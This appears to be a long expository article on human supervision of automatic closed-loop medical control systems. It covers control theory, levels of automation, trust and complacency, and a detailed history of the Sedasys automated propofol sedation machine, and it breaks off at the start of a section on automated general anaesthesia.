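# Human supervision and the adoption of automatic control systems in clinical care

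## How an automatic clinical control system works and what its supervisor does

Physiologic closed-loop control automatically adjusts a medical treatment using feedback from a sensor on the patient. The system measures blood pressure, brain activity, oxygen or blood sugar every few seconds or minutes and changes a drug infusion, ventilator setting or insulin dose in response. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (Von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) traces its use in ventilation to 1953, when Saxton's team made an iron lung that adjusted itself to the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

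Engineers and clinicians have since built these systems, called closed-loop systems for short, for anaesthesia, blood pressure, fluids and diabetes. In trials, many hold their target at least as well as clinicians do, but uptake has been uneven. Some patients wear a system day and night, hospitals hardly use others, and one well-known product left the market. People disagree about why, and about what the person watching the machine can reasonably do. The second question has come up again with AI systems that act by themselves in high-stakes work.

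### The loop

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists three kinds of component in these systems: sensors, control algorithms and actuators. It is nonbinding guidance for manufacturers from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The patient completes the control loop and is less predictable than the other parts.

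An automatic clinical control system has the same layout as cruise control in a car. The driver picks a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and a computer opens the throttle when a hill slows the car. A clinical system could treat an intensive care patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping. A clinician sets a target (the value at which the system tries to hold the measured variable), such as a mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg, and a sensor in an artery measures the actual pressure. If it is 62 mmHg, the algorithm computes an error of 8 mmHg and speeds up a pump that delivers phenylephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. As the pressure rises and the error shrinks, the algorithm slows the pump. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues, 2019) lists this pairing of a pressure sensor with a drug that acts on the vessels among its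 examples of current research.

A nurse can do all of this by hand. Von Platen and colleagues describe ordinary care as a loop too, in which the clinician acts as the controller, comparing measurements with a goal and changing the settings. That loop exists only while the clinician is there. When the nurse turns to another patient, the pump keeps running at the last rate set, even if the pressure changes.

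Ordinary medical equipment already uses plenty of feedback control, which is easy to confuse with the kind discussed here. An infusion pump set to 10 ml an hour may check and correct its own motor, but it is regulating only itself. Von Platen and colleagues call this device-internal control, and their example is a ventilator that keeps the oxygen in the delivered gas at the fraction the clinician chose. They also describe an in-between case, pressure-controlled ventilation, where the patient's lungs push back on the machine but the controlled quantity is still a pressure in the airway. Control becomes physiologic when the target is a property of the patient, such as the oxygen in the blood. The same pump can be used for either kind of control, depending on whether the clinician specifies an infusion rate or a blood pressure.

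The algorithm need not be elaborate. One of the commonest in industry and medicine alike is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which in its ideal form computes

u = k × [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d (de/dt) ]

where u is the output (here the pump rate) and e is the error. The first term in the bracket responds to the present error, the second to error that has piled up over time, the third to how fast the error is changing. The piled-up term earns its place when something keeps pushing the pressure down. If a slow bleed holds it 3 mmHg below target, that term keeps growing until the pump has made up the difference. An engineer chooses the constants k, Tᵢ and T_d, and values that suit one patient may suit the next one badly, which is why some designs adjust their own constants as they go. Model predictive control is more ambitious: a mathematical model of the patient forecasts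 several steps ahead, the computer finds the best sequence of doses, carries out only the first, and repeats the calculation at the next reading. Fuzzy-logic controllers encode graded if-then rules, often taken from clinicians ("if the pressure is low and falling, raise the rate a lot").

Delay is a well-known cause of failure in such loops. If a drug takes minutes to act, or a sensor takes minutes to respond, the algorithm adds more before the effect of the first correction appears. It overshoots the target, then cuts back too far, and the patient's readings swing up and down. Von Platen and colleagues report that this happened in 1978 to a system for controlling blood acidity that Coon's group tested on dogs. The system used a slow sensor in an artery.

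Because clinicians seldom change the target, the system mostly works to return the patient to it after a disturbance. FDA's examples include other drugs, a change of position and a meal. The system can respond to these only through the variables it measures, while a clinician setting the same infusion would also notice that the patient looks grey or that the drain is filling with blood. FDA asks manufacturers to identify this difference in information wherever accepted care relies on a full assessment of the patient and the device uses a single number.

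### From advice to action without consent

Closed-loop systems differ in their level of automation, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting they do without a person's consent. The usual scale for describing this has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on undersea vehicles and manipulators that an operator controlled from a distance. In the standard version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000 in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the person does everything at level 1 and the computer offers a full set of options at level 2. At higher levels, the computer narrows the options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, carries it out unless the person objects in time, and finally acts without asking.

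For the blood-pressure infusion, the most important difference between levels of automation is whether the system waits for the nurse's approval before acting. An advisory system displays "raise the rate to 12 ml an hour" and changes nothing until the nurse accepts. A system one level higher makes the change unless the nurse cancels it within, say, thirty seconds. The nurse formally has the final decision in both cases, but if the nurse is distracted, the advisory system leaves the treatment unchanged while the other makes a change that nobody has checked.

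A single machine can also combine several levels of automation, adjusting the dose freely within limits and requiring consent to go beyond them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels in a simulated control task, on the idea that people who still do some of the work stay better informed about it. Parasuraman and colleagues state more generally that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and that it can bring new coordination demands.

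### The supervisor's tasks, and Bainbridge's objection

The supervisor is the person who sets the target, watches the system and takes over when needed. That is usually a clinician, though with an insulin pump at home it is the patient. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, draws the arrangement as one loop inside another, with the computer controlling the process and the person controlling the computer. His supervisor has six tasks, which translate to the bedside without much strain:

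- planning, which includes deciding what pressure this patient needs and whether the system suits the patient at all
- instructing (Sheridan's word is "teach"), which means entering the target and the limits
- monitoring the automatic execution
- discovering when the machine has failed or has finished its task
- intervening, either to take manual control or to reprogram the machine
- learning from accumulated experience

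Sheridan was writing about engineers' systems, but he considered hospitals early on. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) grouped medical patient monitoring with running chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft.

Khodaei and colleagues write that, at a high level, automated therapy differs little from manual therapy, except that the clinician no longer has to handle the pump and can concentrate on goals and results. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a scoping review, similarly argues that the machine takes over tasks that need a lot of attention but little thought, which frees clinicians to focus on harder decisions.

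*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known reply, predates both papers. It argues that a designer who automates whatever can be automated leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which are watching for rare failures and dealing with them when they occur. Doing the dull work that the machine took over had kept the operator able to handle these tasks.

Bainbridge argues that manual skill fades without use, starting with the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A formerly expert operator who takes over may therefore make the process oscillate, as a badly tuned controller does, at a moment when something is probably already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator also loses touch with the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators in process plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an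 hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time for this. She also cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for more than about thirty minutes on a source where very little happened. Alarms help, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm has failed.

A controller can hide a failure by compensating for it. In the blood-pressure example, a patient who is bleeding internally may show a steady 70 mmHg for an hour while the drug rate creeps upward, and by the time the pressure drops, the pump cannot raise the dose any further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movement in the variables and fail obviously. Checking the controller's decisions is also difficult. If the computer is there because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the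 person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge accepts that a computer may therefore have to use slower or cruder methods so that the operator can follow them. On that reasoning, a controller built from a clinician's if-then rules has an advantage over a better-performing one that solves an optimisation problem every few seconds.

She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most reliable systems, which almost never need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

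It is unclear how far this applies to hospitals. Bainbridge drew on process plants and flight decks and had no data on clinicians. An anaesthetist whose drug pump runs automatically is still managing the airway and fluids and working with the surgeon, so the description of an operator passively watching a screen fits poorly. Loss of skill also depends on how often clinicians use automatic control. A clinician who uses it for one patient in fifty keeps nearly all their manual practice, and the concern becomes serious only where automatic control is routine. Bainbridge similarly acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience as part of their normal work.

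### Trust and its failures

Supervisors who cannot check every decision have to rely on the machine to some degree. The standard account of how they come to do so is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is a behaviour that often accompanies trust but also depends on other factors, including workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An unused machine in a hospital is therefore weak evidence that anyone distrusts it.

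According to Lee and See, trust in automation rests on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been and how well it can do the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithm seems suited to the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A nurse might trust the blood-pressure system because it has held the pressure well all week, because its rules make sense to her, or because she knows its designers meant it for patients like this one. Trust based on only one of these is fragile. A nurse who knows only the system's track record may stop trusting it after a single bad night.

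A supervisor's trust is calibrated when they rely on the system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants, and no more. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust", which leads to misuse, and too little "distrust", which leads to disuse. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. They add that trust that is right on average is not enough. A clinician's trust should also vary with the system's mode and the patient, since a system that warrants confidence when a patient is stable may warrant very little during a haemorrhage.

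FDA's 2023 guidance lists four ways automation can impair its user and one machine state in which the user may have to take over again. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the blood-pressure infusion.

| Term | FDA's definition, paraphrased | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Users' tendency to give greater belief to information from automation without verifying it | The display shows 70 mmHg and the nurse accepts it, although a clot has blocked the sensor line |
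| Complacency | Monitoring the technology less regularly or less vigilantly, out of lower suspicion of error and stronger belief in its accuracy | After weeks without trouble the nurse looks at the system hourly instead of every ten minutes |
| Loss of situational awareness | Reduced awareness of the state of the patient or the technology because a device automates clinical decisions and their execution | The nurse does not know that the drug rate has doubled since noon |
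| Skill degradation | Reduced ability to decide and to execute, which can lead to forgetting and decay of skill, when automation consistently executes the clinical choices | A nurse who has not adjusted the drug by hand for a year overshoots |
| Fallback mode | The mode or state that the device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault | The sensor comes loose, and the pump holds its last rate and sounds an alarm |

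A fallback mode covers only the faults that the device detects. A blocked line that still gives a plausible reading won't trigger it, and only a person who checks will find the fault. When the fallback does work, it forces a takeover, in which the supervisor resumes manual control. How well that goes depends on the other four problems.

The FDA's definition of complacency attributes it to the user's beliefs, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. In one experiment they cite, operators with several tasks monitored worst when the automation was highly and constantly reliable; for operators with only one task, reliability made no difference. Attitude alone is also a poor predictor of how well people monitor. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people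 who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught 53.4% of the failures under constant reliability, against 18.7% for low scorers. Merritt and colleagues also report the suggestion that paying less attention to a very reliable machine may be rational. A nurse with three patients has to neglect something, and a system that has not failed in a year is a sensible choice, although it can still fail. Giving that nurse fewer patients would probably help more than telling her to be more suspicious of the system.

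### Holding a target, helping a patient, and being adopted

Most studies of closed-loop systems report a process measure, such as the share of time in range, which shows how well the system holds its target. Process measures are far easier to collect than patient outcomes such as survival, complications or days on a ventilator. Von Platen and colleagues describe several studies, mostly in newborns, that compared automatic with manual oxygen control by the time spent at target. The automatic system did as well or better in every one. The studies they tabulate had fifteen patients or fewer, which is far too few to show a difference in deaths or lung damage, though it is enough to show one in time at target.

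A system can stay within its target range all the time and still harm the patient. For example, a ventilator that controls carbon dioxide may need very large breaths or high pressures to reach its target, and those can injure the lungs. Time in range is a reasonable stand-in for patient outcomes when good evidence links the target to them. Without that evidence, it is not irrational for a clinician to be unimpressed by more time in range.

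"Adoption" needs similar care, because people use the word for at least four events. A regulator approves a device for sale, a hospital buys it, clinicians switch it on for some share of the patients who could have it, and they keep using it. Continued use means both getting through a whole case without reverting to manual and still using the device a year later, when the person who championed it has moved on. Each event can happen without the next. Von Platen and colleagues name three oxygen controllers that had reached the market by 2020, but a product on the market may still go unused. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant that had fully adopted automation if measured by purchases, but managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

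Where uptake has been slow, there are several possible explanations. Clinicians may distrust the systems or have seen no proof that patients do better with them. A system may save no labour if somebody has to stand beside it anyway, and it may fit badly with how the work is organised. Hospitals and doctors may fear liability for what it does, or regulation may make it slow and costly to bring to market. Von Platen and colleagues add the possibility that many clinicians do not know these systems exist.

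## Sedasys: automated sedation for endoscopy, 2008 to 2016

Sedasys was a machine for sedating patients during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the large bowel or down the throat into the stomach. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, applied to the FDA for approval in March 2008, launched the machine in American hospitals in 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. Anaesthesiologists resisted the machine, and press accounts of the withdrawal focused on their resistance. But the machine also had trouble paying for itself, and its heaviest user later got similar results from nurses using ordinary infusion pumps.

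American endoscopy units usually sedated patients in one of two ways. In the first, a nurse gave a benzodiazepine (often midazolam) and an opioid (often fentanyl) on the orders of the gastroenterologist doing the procedure. In the second, an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist gave propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic that sedates more reliably and wears off faster. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, cite an estimate that using anaesthesiologists for low-risk endoscopies costs the United States hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Gastroenterologists could not simply give propofol themselves, because its FDA label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia. Too much propofol stops a patient's breathing, and it has no antidote. Ethicon believed that close automatic monitoring would allow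 a gastroenterologist and a nurse to give the drug safely.

### What the machine did by itself

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes a bedside unit that followed the patient from preparation to recovery and a procedure-room unit that held the pump. Together they measured blood oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing (from the carbon dioxide in exhaled air) and responsiveness. To test responsiveness, the system gave an audible prompt and a vibration, and the patient had to squeeze a handset. The prompts came every three to five minutes, according to Lin and colleagues. A patient who squeezed late or not at all was probably more deeply sedated than intended, so the machine restricted any increase in the infusion rate. If a patient could not use the handset because of deafness or severe arthritis, the nurse checked responsiveness and entered the result.

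The clinician chose the dose rate. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then moved to the chosen rate. The initial rate could not exceed 75 µg/kg/min. For a 70 kg patient, that is 5.25 mg/min, or about half a millilitre of the standard solution every minute.

If the patient winced, the clinician could press a button for an extra 0.25 mg/kg, or 17.5 mg for the same patient. The pump delivered this at 450 ml an hour, or 1.25 mg a second, so the extra dose took about 14 seconds to give as much drug as 200 seconds of infusion at the initial maximum rate. The machine then blocked another extra dose for 90 seconds, and it required three minutes between increases in the infusion rate. Both lockouts were meant to stop an impatient clinician from adding more before the last dose had taken full effect.

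Two kinds of alarm linked the monitors to the pump. A yellow alarm sounded when blood oxygen fell to 92% or breathing slowed. The machine then paused the propofol and, once the reading recovered, restarted it at a lower rate. A red alarm for low oxygen or for apnoea (a pause in breathing) stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it by hand. Red alarms for heart rate and blood pressure did not change the infusion. FDA explains that a drop in blood pressure may be a reflex reaction to the procedure, and cutting the sedative could then be the wrong response, so the physician has to look at the patient and decide. The machine also raised the oxygen supply automatically, from 2 litres a minute to 8 when saturation dropped below 96%, and to 12 at 88% or less.

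Sources disagree about whether Sedasys was a closed-loop system. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a later review, calls it one, but Lin and colleagues say it was not, because it could never increase the drug on its own. Under the definition used here, it was closed-loop in one direction, because it reduced or stopped propofol without anyone's approval but left every increase to a person. Unlike systems that automate full anaesthesia, which raise and lower the dose to hold a target depth, Sedasys had no target depth.

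Clinicians therefore still did a lot of the adjusting. In the colonoscopy part of the main trial, they gave at least one extra dose in 77% of procedures, and extra doses made up 27% of all propofol given. They could give an extra dose even during a red alarm for apnoea, after a warning on the screen, and only the 90-second lockout prevented them from doing so.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

The evidence for approval came from a randomised trial reported by Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011) in *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*. Ethicon funded the trial, employed one of the five authors and had consulting agreements with the other four. Eight American centres treated 1,000 adults between March and October 2007, 496 with Sedasys and 504 with a benzodiazepine and an opioid at the site's usual doses. In both groups a nurse without training in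 general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and everyone knew which treatment the patient was getting.

No group received propofol from an anaesthesia professional, so the trial could not show whether Sedasys was a fair substitute for the specialist. It could show whether Sedasys worked better than the older drugs, though some of any advantage would come from propofol rather than the machine.

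The main outcome was a measure of low blood oxygen that combines how often, how far and how long saturation stayed below 90%, ignoring dips of 15 seconds or less. If depth is counted from the 90% line, a patient who spends 30 seconds at 86% scores 30 × 4 = 120. Pambianco and colleagues reported a mean of 23.6 for Sedasys and 88.0 for the older drugs (p = 0.028). FDA analysed the two procedures separately:

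| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, older drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, older drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients with apnoea over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time, minutes | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
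| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |
| Patients' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 87.9 |

The oxygen result was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). Two of the eight centres accounted for about four-fifths of the total low-oxygen score among colonoscopy patients on the older drugs, although the difference remained significant when the FDA excluded those centres.

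Patients stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds about equally often in both groups, which makes the oxygen result harder to interpret. The trial required at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute for everyone, but only Sedasys automatically increased the supply when saturation dipped. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra oxygen rather than from better dosing. That would still benefit the patient, but a much simpler device could provide it.

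Patients recovered faster with Sedasys, and the doctors clearly preferred it. Patients' satisfaction differed by two or three points. This difference was statistically significant when Pambianco and colleagues pooled the procedures, but it narrowly missed significance in each of the FDA's separate analyses.

The published adverse event rates, 5.8% for Sedasys and 8.7% for the older drugs, deserve some caution because staff who knew which treatment each patient received decided what counted as an adverse event. By FDA's count, the monitors recorded low oxygen in 35 Sedasys patients and 80 patients on the older drugs. Staff logged it as an adverse event in 1 of the Sedasys patients and 28 of the others. Some episodes on the older drugs were deeper and longer, which could explain part of the difference. Neither group had a serious adverse event that FDA attributed to the sedation or the device.

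One safety finding favoured the older drugs. Twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) had at least one episode of deeper sedation than intended, against five (1.0%) on the older drugs. Some did not respond to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. A simple chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could account for the difference. But the label for the drug Sedasys delivered requires anaesthesia training, so FDA had reason to worry about the training of the staff in the room even without being sure that the machine was worse than midazolam.

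### Refusal, appeal and approval

The FDA's outside advisers met on 28 May 2009 and voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions. They agreed unanimously that one person with at least a nurse's training should do nothing except watch the machine and manage the patient's airway. They liked the extra monitoring and the automatic oxygen. They had doubts about over-sedation, the lack of a standard dose in the comparison group, the small number of centres, and the use of an oxygen score as a stand-in for harm.

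FDA turned the application down anyway, in a letter dated 26 February 2010. It concluded that the episodes of deep sedation did not support letting a wider group of people give propofol. Ethicon had proposed training in managing those episodes and in keeping an airway open, but it had not measured either programme's effect on patient outcomes. European and Canadian regulators approved the machine three months later.

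Ethicon appealed, and a disputes panel was due to meet on 14 December 2011. FDA (2011) cancelled the meeting because the company had withdrawn its petition. The trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported that Ethicon withdrew in return for FDA reviewing the application again (*FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*).

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013. In its announcement, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), Johnson & Johnson claimed that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". The FDA's summary from the same approval lists more frequent deeper-than-intended sedation as the machine's main risk.

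Hospitals could use Sedasys only for adults in classes I and II of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of physical health, meaning healthy people and those with mild disease. The person giving the sedation needed special training, including simulated emergencies, and could not help with the procedure. An anaesthesia professional had to be "immediately available", which FDA defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency.

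Ethicon could get the last condition lifted by completing two studies. One would follow 866 patients and check whether staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond could keep the restriction in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients and would fail after two rescues by an anaesthesia professional, or after one if the cause was poor training. These requirements were demanding, but a regulator that wants evidence about very rare emergencies has few other options. They also meant that Ethicon had to sell the restricted version for long enough to complete both studies.

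FDA lists both Sedasys post-approval studies as terminated. The alarm study stopped at 51 patients, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

A Class 1 recall of Sedasys, the most serious kind, began on 13 May 2015, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of FDA's entry held by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Disinfecting methods that the instructions did not specify had degraded the plastic of the control unit. Nothing in the entry concerns the dosing software, so the recall is poor evidence that automated sedation was dangerous. PlainRecalls' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2015) puts the number of units at 14, which suggests that few machines were in use.

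Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the business. The company said it wanted to concentrate on "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities", according to a surgical trade magazine (Gapinski, 2016). It denied that safety had played any part.

### The anaesthesiologists' objections

The American Society of Anesthesiologists called the idea of a machine replacing human expertise dangerous, according to MIT Technology Review. The society also claimed that a machine could not exercise the same care and diligence as a trained professional, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary of Sedasys's failure.

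The objection is hard to test in that general form, but FDA's refusal contained a more specific version. Sedation with propofol can deepen without warning, and someone must then open the airway and perhaps breathe for the patient. Anaesthesiologists do this all the time, but endoscopy nurses rarely do. Stopping the pump helps, but the drug already in the blood keeps acting for some minutes. Bainbridge's argument about rare takeovers applies here with some force, because the better the machine worked, the less practice its users would get.

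Supporters pointed out that endoscopy nurses already gave midazolam and fentanyl, which can also stop a patient's breathing, and usually with less monitoring than Sedasys provided. FDA's advisers thought the machine raised the standard of care for that reason. Lin and colleagues reported that in 2,677 colonoscopies with Sedasys at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, only two patients needed a mask and bag to help them breathe, each for less than a minute. In one case the endoscopist called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist needed to act.

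The figures came from low-risk outpatients treated with an anaesthesia professional in the building, so they support using the machine as FDA approved it. They are weaker support for using it with no specialist nearby. Gapinski quotes William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist who ran anaesthesia services for a South Carolina hospital group, as saying that some endoscopy units hoped to use it in place of an anaesthesia provider. He called that "off-label and dangerous", and suspected that fear of lawsuits put facilities off.

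Anaesthesiologists also stood to lose fees, which is a good reason to check their argument but does not refute it. The FDA, which had no fees at stake, raised much the same concern based on the trial data.

Why the society dropped its opposition is less clear. MIT Technology Review reported that the group relented once Johnson & Johnson agreed to limit the machine to procedures such as colonoscopy. But the application had been for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy since at least 2008. The provisions for training and an on-site specialist changed between the refusal and the approval, and those changes seem more likely to have mattered. In 2016 Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the society who had chaired its committee on Sedasys, told Gapinski that he was disappointed to see the machine go.

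### The hospitals that used it

Gapinski counted four facilities in the initial rollout: Virginia Mason, ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, Rhode Island Hospital and Loma Linda University Medical Center in California. The recall entry lists Texas but not California, so there may have been a fifth. Virginia Mason had seven machines by December 2014. If the recall covered all seven, Virginia Mason had half the affected units in the country.

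Virginia Mason is also the only one of these hospitals with a detailed published record. Its staff started with two machines in September 2014 and within about three months were using Sedasys for almost all low-risk outpatient endoscopies. Lin and colleagues compared the first year's colonoscopies with 2,286 from the year before, when the unit used midazolam and fentanyl. Mean time in the recovery room fell from 45.6 to 31.0 minutes, and the share of patients who arrived there awake rose from 49% to 83%. Doctors completed the procedure about as often as before (98.8% against 99.0%). The nurses were anxious about the machine at first but became its strongest supporters.

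Five of the authors had been paid or unpaid consultants to the Sedasys company. The paper's before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes in the unit, and it has no complication figures for the earlier year. Still, the hospital moved nearly all its eligible patients to the machine within months, so distrust was not much of a problem there.

Loma Linda, by contrast, reduced its use of Sedasys. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, told Gapinski that the hospital first used the machine for every colonoscopy patient who met the criteria. It then left the machine off most of the time, using it only for patients whom the older drugs sedated poorly, because the disposable parts added to the cost of each case and setup took longer. Volk thought the machine improved safety and satisfaction for those patients but did not necessarily add efficiency.

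### Why it did not sell

Professional opposition probably mattered most before the launch, when it may have contributed to the delay. The Becker's ASC article *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* describes "tremendous pushback" against the machine's sale and marketing. This opposition does not explain why Loma Linda, which already owned the machine, stopped using it for most patients.

Another suggestion is that the sedation was too light. FDA approved the machine for minimal to moderate sedation, in which patients can still respond to speech or touch, whereas an anaesthesia professional can sedate more deeply. Endoscopists used to a motionless patient might well have found Sedasys less satisfactory. The doctors in the trial were much happier with it than with midazolam, but that comparison does not show whether they would have preferred deeper sedation. At Virginia Mason, only 4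 of the 2,677 patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable from too little sedation. The doctors there used much more propofol than those in the trial, averaging 251 mg per colonoscopy against 105 mg, partly because they were giving up fentanyl. These results suggest that doctors could achieve the sedation they wanted within the approved limits, at least after practice. The results are weak evidence about endoscopists who already had an anaesthesiologist in the room and chose not to buy the machine.

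The restriction to healthier patients reduced the market. Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia services company, told Gapinski that very few patients are in class I and that colonoscopy patients are mostly in class II or III. His claim looks overstated for a low-risk outpatient unit like Virginia Mason's, where 31% of Sedasys patients were in class I and 67% in class II. A hospital with sicker patients would have had less use for the machine.

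Johnson & Johnson dropped Sedasys while it was cutting jobs and restructuring its device business, which accounts for the timing. But the company still chose which products to keep, and an insider had told the *Wall Street Journal* that interest in Sedasys never met expectations. The restructuring does not explain why sales were weak.

### Whose labour the machine removed

Supporters expected Sedasys to save money by removing the need for an anaesthesia professional. Gapinski cites Noback's estimate that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. On those figures the saving was large, but only where an anaesthesia provider had been giving the sedation, and the money saved went mainly to whoever had been paying the provider's fee.

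Noback explained that the gastroenterologist and the facility typically received a bundled payment that covered the procedure and the sedation equipment, supplies and drugs. An anaesthesia provider billed separately. When a hospital switched to Sedasys, the insurer no longer paid the separate fee, but the hospital had to spend up to $200,000 on the machine and pay for the disposables out of the bundle. The insurer might save $1,000 on a patient, and the hospital might lose $175. Lin and colleagues also wrote that endoscopy practices had significant financial incentives to keep using anaesthesia providers. They hoped that a single payment for everything, including anaesthesia, would change those incentives.

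Where nurses had been giving midazolam and fentanyl, as at Virginia Mason, Sedasys had no anaesthesia professional to replace. It could not replace the nurse either, since FDA required someone to watch the patient and do nothing else. Savings had to come from faster recovery. Virginia Mason cut recovery-room overtime by 32%, saving a little over $14,000 a month. Its staff did roughly 300 Sedasys procedures a month, so the saving was less than $50 per procedure, well short of Noback's $150 to $200. Faster recovery also frees up beds, which may be worth more than the overtime, but a hospital benefits only if other patients are waiting for them.

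The effect of requiring an anaesthesia professional on site depended on the facility. A large hospital already has several in the building, but a free-standing endoscopy centre might have to employ one to stand by, and under the payment rules Noback described, that person could not bill for the Sedasys patients. A centre with six procedure rooms could in principle replace six professionals with one, but a centre with a single room would still need one. All four facilities on Gapinski's list were hospitals or medical centres, whereas seven of the eight trial sites had been outpatient surgery or endoscopy centres. This pattern would be expected if the requirement deterred smaller centres, though Ethicon may have chosen hospitals for its launch for other reasons.

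When Sedasys was no longer available, doctors and nurses at Virginia Mason copied its dosing and safety protocol onto the hospital's ordinary programmable pumps, and the nurse made the dose reductions that the machine had made automatically. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,331 patients treated this way with 3,603 earlier Sedasys patients. Mean recovery time was 24.8 minutes with the nurse-controlled pumps and 31.7 minutes with Sedasys. Four of the nurses' patients and eight of the Sedasys patients needed help breathing with a mask, as did three of 3,809 patients who had received midazolam and fentanyl. These events were too rare to show which method was safest, and the team already had two years of experience with Sedasys when it switched to the pumps. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from propofol, a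 careful protocol and a nurse with no other duties, rather than from the automation.

On that view, Sedasys was valuable mostly for its approval, which gave gastroenterologists a way to use propofol within FDA's rules. Nurses who give propofol with ordinary pumps work outside the drug's American label, and hospital rules, insurers and liability have held that practice back. Clinicians elsewhere have gone further with nurse-administered propofol without a machine. *The stepwise implementation of a safe and effective Endoscopist-Directed Nurse-Administered Propofol Sedation* (Godambe, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 118 colonoscopies in Queensland in which trained nurses gave propofol with 118 in which an anaesthetist did. The Sedasys trial did not include this comparison, but 118 patients in each group are far too few to detect a difference in emergencies that happen once in several hundred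 cases.

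## Automatic delivery of general anaesthesia

Unlike Sedasys, closed-loop systems for general anaesthesia automatically raise the dose as well as lower it. The patients are unconscious and often paralysed, and an anaesthetist stays in charge throughout. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Bickford and others used the brain's electrical activity to control an anaesthetic gas. In randomised trials, such systems have usually kept patients closer to a chosen depth of anaesthesia than anaesthetists did by hand. Japan approved a commercial system in 2022. The next year, its developers wrote that no closed-loop system for intravenous anaesthetics was in wide clinical use (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*).

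### Dosing from the bispectral index

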